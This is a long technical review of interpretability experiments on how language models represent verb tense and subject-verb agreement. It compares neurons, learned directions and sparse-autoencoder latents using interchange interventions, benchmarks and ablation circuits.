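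Some of the apparent transfer from English to German may have nothing to do with tense. Strengthening the present-tense latents at layer 16 raised German accuracy from 60% to as much as 71%, but weakening them there raised it to 72%. If the latents represented the present tense in German, these opposite changes should have had opposite effects.

The test is also easier to pass than the one Klerings and colleagues used, because steering pushes the model towards an answer that the cue already supports. The model only had to pick an option, so the results don't show whether steering would make its sentences less fluent. Even without steering, the reconstruction errors of a publicly available SAE reduced English accuracy to between 9% and 14%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the researchers trained their own SAEs.

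A small, informal patching experiment on Pythia-70M tested next-word tense more directly. It used ten pairs of prompts, such as "While the teacher was/is talking, the student", and measured the model's preference for past over present forms of 123 verbs. The SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream had about 590,000 latents in total. Keeping 1,000 of these latents at their values from the "was" prompts, and setting the rest to their values from the "is" prompts, was enough to recover the model's original preference for past forms.

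The most important latents in the early layers were active at "was" or "is", and around layer 3 attention moved the information to the last token. The model might be following a crude rule that verbs after "was" are past. Adding a present-tense relative clause, as in "While the teacher who lives here was talking", would make the task a little harder, but putting the present-tense verb after "was" would be a stricter test.

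### Past tense in RAVEL

Comparing neurons with directions requires running both methods on the same activations with the same goal. Huang and colleagues designed the RAVEL benchmark for this purpose. Verbs are one of its five entity types, and each of the 986 verbs has four attributes: definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person singular form. The main experiments use Llama 2 7B and 600 of these verbs for which the model usually gives the right answers.

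Suppose the base prompt asks for the past tense of "walk" and the source prompt contains "jump". The researchers swap part of the residual stream at the last token of the verb, after layer 7. If the swapped part encodes past tense, the model should now answer "jumped". The Cause score is the share of cases where it does. The same swap should leave the other attributes unchanged, so a prompt for the third-person form of "walk" should still give "walks". The Iso score is the share of cases where this holds, and the final score is the average of the two.

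The table gives the results for verbs that were not in the training data, in percent.

| Attribute | Mask: others unchanged | Mask: target changed | Mask: average | DAS: others unchanged | DAS: target changed | DAS: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | 22.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 90.3 | 12.0 | 51.2 |
| Past tense | 16.3 | 88.7 | 52.5 | 11.9 | 92.0 | 52.0 |
| Pronunciation | 10.2 | 58.0 | 34.1 | 89.4 | 19.5 | 54.5 |
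| Third-person form | 14.2 | 87.0 | 50.6 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 49.7 |
| All four | 15.7 | 71.2 | 43.4 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.8 |

DAS beats the mask by 8.4 points overall, but the two methods tie on past tense. Both change the past form in about nine cases out of ten, and both usually change at least one other attribute too.

Two trivial strategies would each average 50. Swapping the entire vector would ideally change every attribute, giving a Cause score of 100 and an Iso score of 0, and swapping nothing would give the reverse. On past tense, both methods behave much like a full swap. On definition and pronunciation, DAS comes close to swapping nothing, while the mask disturbs the other attributes and often fails to change the target. DAS therefore leads overall because it does slightly better than a trivial strategy on these two non-grammatical attributes, while the mask does worse than that.

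Scores on past tense are poor because of how RAVEL defines the attribute. Each verb's value is its own past form, so 986 verbs have 986 different values. To change "walked" into "jumped", an intervention has to change which verb the model represents. The model will then also give "jumps" as the third-person form, which counts as a failure to isolate past tense. No choice of neurons or directions could easily avoid this, because both forms depend on which verb it is.

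Huang and colleagues' linear probes had the same difficulty. They identified the past form perfectly when familiar verbs appeared in new prompts, but their accuracy on new verbs was 0%, because a classifier can't output a form that wasn't among its training labels. Accuracy on new cities was 96% when the probes identified a city's continent, which has only six possible values.

The researchers also trained versions of both methods to change the target while preserving the other attributes. For the continent of new cities, this version of DAS changed the target in 69% of cases and preserved the other attributes in 92%, so the method can work well when many entities share a value. For past tense, it changed the target in only 1% of cases and preserved the others in 88%. The corresponding mask changed the target in 71% of cases and preserved the others in 33%. The average of its two scores is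 52, higher than the 45 for DAS but still close to that of a trivial strategy.

RAVEL's past-tense scores therefore don't provide evidence about tense as a grammatical category. A suitable test would change only the verb's tense, for example with a swap from "Yesterday she" into "Every day she". To pass a test of isolation, the swap would have to leave the choice of verb, the number and the aspect unchanged. If both methods were limited to one dimension, the test would compare the best neuron with the best direction.

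### Neurons, directions and latents on other tasks

On tasks with better-defined variables, directions have a clearer advantage. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested which parts of an activation represent a given variable in a model's reasoning. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and facts about cities, but no grammar. The table gives the percentage of interchange interventions that produced the expected answer, averaged over layers.

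| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on SAE latents | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the answer, simple questions, Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the answer, school science, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

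DAS performed best overall. All the methods performed at chance on the carried digit in Gemma, perhaps because that model has no such variable or stores it nonlinearly.

Masks on neurons did nearly as well as DAS when each method was used at its best layer, although the average gap was larger. DAS found the answer's position in school science questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for the mask. For the continent, the accuracies were 83% and 80%. Like the fitted rotations, DAS has the advantage of using the labels to construct its axes.

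Masks on neurons and masks on SAE latents are easier to compare fairly, because labels have the same role in both. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the latents were no better than neurons, and the latents did worse in most of the table. This can be consistent with the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that the best single latent is a better detector than the best single residual-stream coordinate, because a mask can combine many neurons that together cover a direction no one neuron matches. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction could also hurt the latents, as they did in the tense experiment.

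If these results also hold for tense, a learned subspace should change it more cleanly than a set of neurons of the same size, by a margin that varies with the layer. A large set of neurons might do nearly as well. The results give less reason to expect a single neuron to have much effect, because the masks could include any number of neurons.

### Effects that an intervention creates

An intervention can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use the swapped direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

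*y* = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

The output equals *x*, and the signal travels through neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is dormant, since its value is always 0.

Let *x* be 1 for past and −1 for present. The source activation is (1, 0, 1) and the base activation is (−1, 0, −1). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (1, 1, 0) to the base, which gives (0, 1, −1). The output is 2 − 1 = 1, which means "past", although neuron 3 still has its value for "present". The swap activated neuron 2, which is dormant, based on the difference in tense recorded in neuron 1, which is disconnected from the output.

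DAS searches for directions with this kind of effect on the output, so it could find such a combination in a real model. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 activations and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the activation space, to zero. Any information about tense in those dimensions cannot affect the output.

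Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Ann". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks the order of the names and found no important role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's activations and another in the residual stream, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was removed by swapping activations along each direction. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

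| What they swapped | MLP activations | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Swapping the whole MLP vector slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the effect remained in the same test. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion, which is reassuring for the results of Huang and colleagues and for most of those in MIB.

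The same mechanism may explain why researchers can often change a fact in a language model by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping an MLP's activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of its weights, so a fact edit could also work through a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

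The three-neuron example gives the first objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, its labels are artificial. Rotating the hidden layer puts the supposedly illusory direction in the place of neuron 3 and makes one of the other two axes disconnected and the other dormant. The network's behaviour does not show which description is right. Makelov and colleagues argue that real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a meaningful direction for the same feature.

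The same problem can arise with neurons. If two neurons both vary with tense but their effects on the output cancel out, swapping only one of them would change the output. Something similar happened with latents in the patching experiment on Pythia-70M. Two latents in the first MLP layer, which responded to "was" and "is", pushed the model towards the wrong tense, but two others that responded to the same words cancelled their effect. A researcher who swapped only the first two could easily misjudge how that layer handles tense.

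The dispute matters most for studies that look for tense in MLP activations, where single neurons are most likely to be meaningful. If swapping one neuron or direction there changes "walks" to "walked", the next step is to swap the layer's whole activation vector. If the full swap also changes the tense, the layer probably carries tense information that the model uses. If it doesn't, the smaller swap may have created an effect that the layer doesn't normally have. A useful check is then whether the part of the direction that reaches the output differs between ordinary past and present sentences.

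## Ablation studies: how many neurons subject–verb agreement depends on

Subject–verb agreement has the best causal evidence at the level of neurons of any grammatical feature. It is easy to test in English, because a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The two prompts differ in one word, and the relative probability of the two verbs is a single value. This evidence concerns grammatical number, and related experiments concern gender, but none of them test tense directly.

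Ablation removes the information in some neurons to measure how much the model depends on them, so it can show how many neurons the model needs to get the verb right, which a probe can't.

### Mean ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Suppose an MLP neuron has the value 2 at "parents" and 0 at "parent". Mean ablation replaces both values with the neuron's average over a dataset, which is 1 if singular and plural subjects are equally common. Later layers then receive the same value in both cases, so the neuron gives them no information about the subject's number. Setting the neuron to 0 would be a worse test because 0 is its normal value for singular subjects and would be evidence that the subject is singular.

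A circuit is a small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. In its simplest form it is a list of neurons, and a fuller description adds the connections between them. To test a list, researchers measure the model's preference *m*, which is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one, averaged over many prompts. They need four values of it:

- *m*(all), with the model intact
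- *m*(none), with every candidate neuron ablated
- *m*(circuit), with every candidate ablated except those in the circuit
- *m*(rest), with only the circuit ablated

Two scores follow from these values:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(all) − *m*(none))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(all) − *m*(none))

A model might prefer "are" after "The parents" by 5 logits when intact and by 1 logit with all candidates ablated. A circuit that keeps the preference at 4.6 logits then has a faithfulness of 0.9. If ablating only that circuit lowers the preference to 1.2 logits, its completeness is 0.05. Lower completeness is better, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

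Both scores are necessary because models can contain redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But ablating that circuit changes nothing, because the other neuron still supplies the information, so the circuit's completeness is 1.

### The earlier verdict against neurons

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb form, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Removing the preference altogether required ablating only a few SAE nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons.

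Part of this gap comes from how Marks and colleagues counted nodes. They counted an SAE's whole reconstruction error at a given place as one node. In Pythia-70M such a node is a vector of 512 numbers, so it can restore far more than one neuron can. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested circuits without error nodes, and leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

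A larger problem is the choice of neurons. Marks and colleagues tested the coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not the MLP activations, where the nonlinearity gives each neuron a special status.

### How a different site and a better ranking changed the result

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and included the MLP activations. They used the same benchmark, which has four templates.

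| Template | Prompt and correct verb | Changed prompt and correct verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

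For each template, the circuit was chosen on 300 pairs of prompts and tested on 40 others. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. The same held in Gemma 2 2B, and the results in Gemma 2 9B were similar.

A rough calculation shows why the site matters so much. Suppose one MLP neuron in Llama carries the subject's number and writes to the MLP output along a direction with some weight on all 4,096 coordinates. If that direction is random relative to the coordinates, and later layers read along it, keeping half of the neuron's effect takes about 500 output coordinates, and keeping 90% takes about 1,800. A researcher who counts MLP outputs would conclude that the subject's number is spread over thousands of neurons, even though a single neuron one step earlier produced it.

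The change of site did not quite close the gap with SAE latents. The rest came from a better way to rank neurons. Ablating each of Llama's MLP neurons separately at every token would take millions of runs, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (value on the original prompt − value on the changed prompt) × slope of *m*

The slope is the rate at which *m* changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. Because the model is nonlinear, the slope can be misleading when the change is large. Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, averages the slope over ten points between the neuron's two values. This takes ten backward passes, and the result can still be noisy in deep models.

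Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching, which they developed at the same time as *RelP* (2025) did. This method needs only one backward pass. It treats every nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, which it calculates separately for each prompt. In models like Llama, an MLP activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. With the nonlinearity frozen, doubling the input multiplies that product by four, so the input times the gradient gives twice the true activation. The method corrects for this by halving the gradient at this step. These approximations affect only which neurons enter the circuit, since the final tests use the unmodified model.

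With this ranking, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as SAE latents. MLP activations also remained the best of the neuron sites when the researchers ranked neurons without the changed prompts. Ranking this way is useful for natural text, which rarely comes in matched pairs.

The earlier conclusion therefore depended mostly on where researchers had looked and how they had ranked what they found. The difference between Pythia and Llama can't explain the reversal, because Arora and colleagues compared both sites and both ranking methods within one model. A poor ranking also makes the circuit larger by including neurons that contribute little, so 200 neurons is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that would do equally well.

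### Two hundred neurons are few, but not one

Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is about one in 2,300. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so a five-word prompt has more than two million combinations of neuron and token, and 200 is an even smaller fraction of those. The 200 entries can also include fewer than 200 different neurons. One neuron in layer 19, for example, appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun before the verb.

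But the model needs more than the circuit for agreement. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention blocks still run and can carry the subject's number to the verb. Each template also has its own circuit, and faithfulness is averaged over prompts. If *m*(none) is 0, a circuit that doubles the preference on half of the prompts and loses it on the rest still has a faithfulness of 1.

Even in a small circuit, no single neuron carries the concept. If 200 neurons contributed equally, each would supply 0.5% of the preference, and removing any one would barely change it. The real contributions are unequal but still spread across many neurons. In a larger circuit for the prepositional-phrase template, the three highest scores at the last noun were 0.52, 0.36 and 0.27, followed by dozens between 0.25 and 0.07.

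The neurons in this circuit also have different roles. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, the neuron in layer 19 responds to plural subjects in English, and another in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be", such as the Italian "siano" and the Dutch "zijn". Together they form a chain from noun to verb, so a search for "the number neuron" could return any of several neurons, depending on the token.

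Arora and colleagues do report one neuron with a large effect, but on factual answers rather than agreement. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples. The circuit for the Dallas question still contained 257 neurons, so one neuron can control an answer that many others help to produce.

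### Eighteen neurons and one direction

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1B. They used prompts like "The guard near the doctors", after which the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. Their circuit has one attention head and 18 MLP neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the last token before the verb.

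Mean-ablating the circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, measured in log probability, and left that verb only about twice as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a prompt with the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to its value on that prompt, making the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the correct one. Intervening on all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised the effect of mean ablation to only 83% and that of replacement to only 88%.

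Many of these neurons are easy to interpret. The table gives the average activations of four of them.

| MLP neuron | Where it acts | Singular subject | Plural subject | Verbs it promotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 5, neuron 3793 | Subject | −0.10 | 3.31 | – |
| Layer 9, neuron 5060 | Subject | −0.11 | 3.55 | – |
| Layer 14, neuron 1160 | Before the verb | −0.06 | 2.88 | are, were, have |
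| Layer 14, neuron 4146 | Before the verb | 1.67 | −0.05 | is, was, has |

The subject neurons detect plurals. On average, they are almost as inactive on singular nouns as on verbs, adjectives and other words that aren't nouns. Yao and colleagues checked this on 447 pairs of nouns, far more than the 16 pairs in their prompts. They don't report how much the values vary within each class, but the averages for singular and plural nouns are far enough apart to suggest that one neuron could identify plurals well. Yet the model has ten such neurons in this circuit alone, so a neuron can detect a grammatical feature well and still account for only a small share of the effect on the output.

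Five of the eight neurons before the verb work against agreement, and ablating all five makes the model's preference for the correct verb about 25% stronger. A search that kept only the neurons that support agreement would find a simpler circuit but describe the model less accurately.

Between the two groups of neurons, number is encoded along a direction. The attention head's output has 256 dimensions, and the researchers used distributed alignment search to find the direction in it that best controlled the verb. Ablating that direction alone removed 71% of the preference, slightly more than ablating the whole head. Ablating the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. A single direction also controlled number in the residual stream, but it appeared to change from layer to layer as MLP neurons added more information. The model thus concentrates number on a few neurons in the MLP activations,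 but encodes it along a direction in the attention head's output and the residual stream.

The circuit also worked on new material. Replacing its activations moved the preference 85% of the way for 36 verbs that the researchers had not used to find it, and 82% of the way for 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. The figure fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons before the verb may work only when the last word is a noun.

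Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand and do not consider the circuit complete. Another attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. The researchers left out the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's predictions too much, and they suspect that this layer creates the number feature.

**The count changes during training.** For each saved version of the model, Yao and colleagues also counted how many subject neurons it took to remove at least half of the preference by ablation and to shift it at least halfway by replacement. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from about 555 after 2,000 training steps to 31 after 143,000. Accuracy was 99% at the earlier step and 95% at the later one. A model can thus handle agreement well using many neurons and later rely on only a few.

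The final count also depends on the random seed. Yao and colleagues examined ten versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed. Two had sudden setbacks in training, and the other eight ended with counts between 6 and 58. The number of neurons that agreement depends on therefore varies even for one architecture and one dataset, and there is no reason to expect a fixed number for tense.

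### Recurrent networks, where single units matter more

The strongest effects of single units come from LSTMs. In 2019, Yair Lakretz and colleagues removed units from an LSTM language model and found some responsible for number agreement. *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) extended the method to French gender and to longer sentences.

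In one study, researchers trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia, each with 1,300 units, and removed one unit at a time. In each model, between one and five units had a large effect when removed. Removing one of these units cut accuracy by more than 40% on some sentences with a distracting noun of the other gender. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), for example, the adjective must agree with the feminine "robe", not the masculine "sac".

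The same units mattered for past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"). This is the closest these experiments come to past tense, but they test the participle's gender, so they don't show whether the units respond to tense.

The design of LSTMs encourages dependence on single units. An LSTM reads one word at a time and must hold a noun's gender in memory until it reaches the adjective, whereas a transformer can look back at the noun through attention. The gates that control an LSTM's memory also act on each unit separately, which favours storing a feature on one unit. These results therefore show that training can produce single units with a large effect on grammar, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in transformers.

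Removing units harmed agreement with feminine nouns much more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the network's default and only feminine requires an active signal. The plural detectors in Pythia-1B follow the same pattern, with singular as the default. If tense works this way too, some neurons might be active for past and almost inactive for present, with no matching set of present-tense neurons.

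### Units shared between kinds of agreement

Neurons that matter for subject–verb agreement might also matter for other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" or "the girls saw themselves". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The units they studied are coordinates of the residual stream at the last token of a sentence.

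For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. That is about 860 units in a model like Llama 3.2 3B. Selections made from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon shared 63% to 95% of their units.

Different kinds of agreement shared between 15% and 23% of their units with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Random selections would share 1%. Part of the overlap may reflect a general response to odd sentences, because units selected using sentences with an unsuitable but grammatical noun or verb overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The tests of irregular forms, the category closest to tense, shared few units even with each other.

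Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7B model. These effects are small given that hundreds of units were zeroed, especially compared with the effect of the 18 neurons in Pythia-1B. One likely reason is that the residual stream's axes are only weakly privileged. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that other directions might reveal structure that is not visible in the individual coordinates.

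Their selection method is another likely reason. As in the rotation tests, the labels mark which sentences are correct, so the selected units may detect errors rather than represent a plural subject. A contrast that changes which continuation is correct avoids this problem. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such contrasts for subject–verb, determiner–noun and pronoun agreement, for example by changing the subject's number so the other verb form becomes correct.

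If ablating a neuron damages agreement, that does not prove the neuron represents agreement either. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined MLP neurons just before the nonlinearity. Unlike ReLU, the smooth nonlinearities in most current models let small negative outputs through. In each layer, the researchers chose the 1% of neurons whose distribution of values was furthest from a bell curve and set only their negative values to 0.

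In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, this caused large drops in grammatical accuracy. Kong and colleagues had to alter the least unusual 20% to 50% of neurons in each layer to raise the models' general prediction error by the same amount, and that left grammar largely intact. In Llama, subject–verb agreement was among the phenomena where accuracy fell most, and the early layers mattered most.

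These neurons are important for agreement but not specific to it. The same change also harmed performance on ellipsis, determiners and words like "ever". One such neuron in Pythia-1.4B separates pairs of similar inputs, such as "for" and "the", by taking a different negative value for each. A researcher who ablated it and tested only agreement could mistake it for an agreement neuron. A search for tense neurons would therefore need to test other grammatical features too and avoid treating negative values as inactivity.

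### What carries over to tense

The choice of where to look should matter for tense too. A study that finds tense spread over thousands of MLP outputs or residual coordinates has not ruled out a small set of MLP activations as the source. With prompts like "Yesterday she" and "Every day she", researchers could rank and ablate neurons as Arora and colleagues did for number.

The neurons that help with agreement probably do not also encode tense. In Pythia-1B, the strongest plural neuron before the verb promotes both present "are" and past "were". It can help the model predict "were" rather than "was", but the model needs something else to predict "were" rather than "are". If tense has similar neurons, they should promote "was", "were" and "had" together, whether the subject is singular or plural.

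Agreement experiments also deliberately hold tense constant. Yao and colleagues avoided opening words like "Yesterday" and converted past-tense verbs from Wikipedia to the present. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of agreement across languages, explicitly specifies the present tense in its prompts. Experiments in English mostly need the present tense because past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for every subject. Tense and agreement are harder to separate in Russian, where verbs agree with the subject's gender in the past tense and with its person and number in the present.

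Tense may also depend on more neurons than number does, because its cues are less local. A verb's number comes from one subject, usually a single noun at a known position, while its tense can come from an adverb, an earlier verb, a date or the style of a whole story. Several of these cues often occur together. Ablating the neurons that respond to "yesterday" might change little, because the verbs in the previous sentence still indicate the past. A short prompt with one cue would probably give a small circuit, while the same test in the middle of a novel could give a much larger one.
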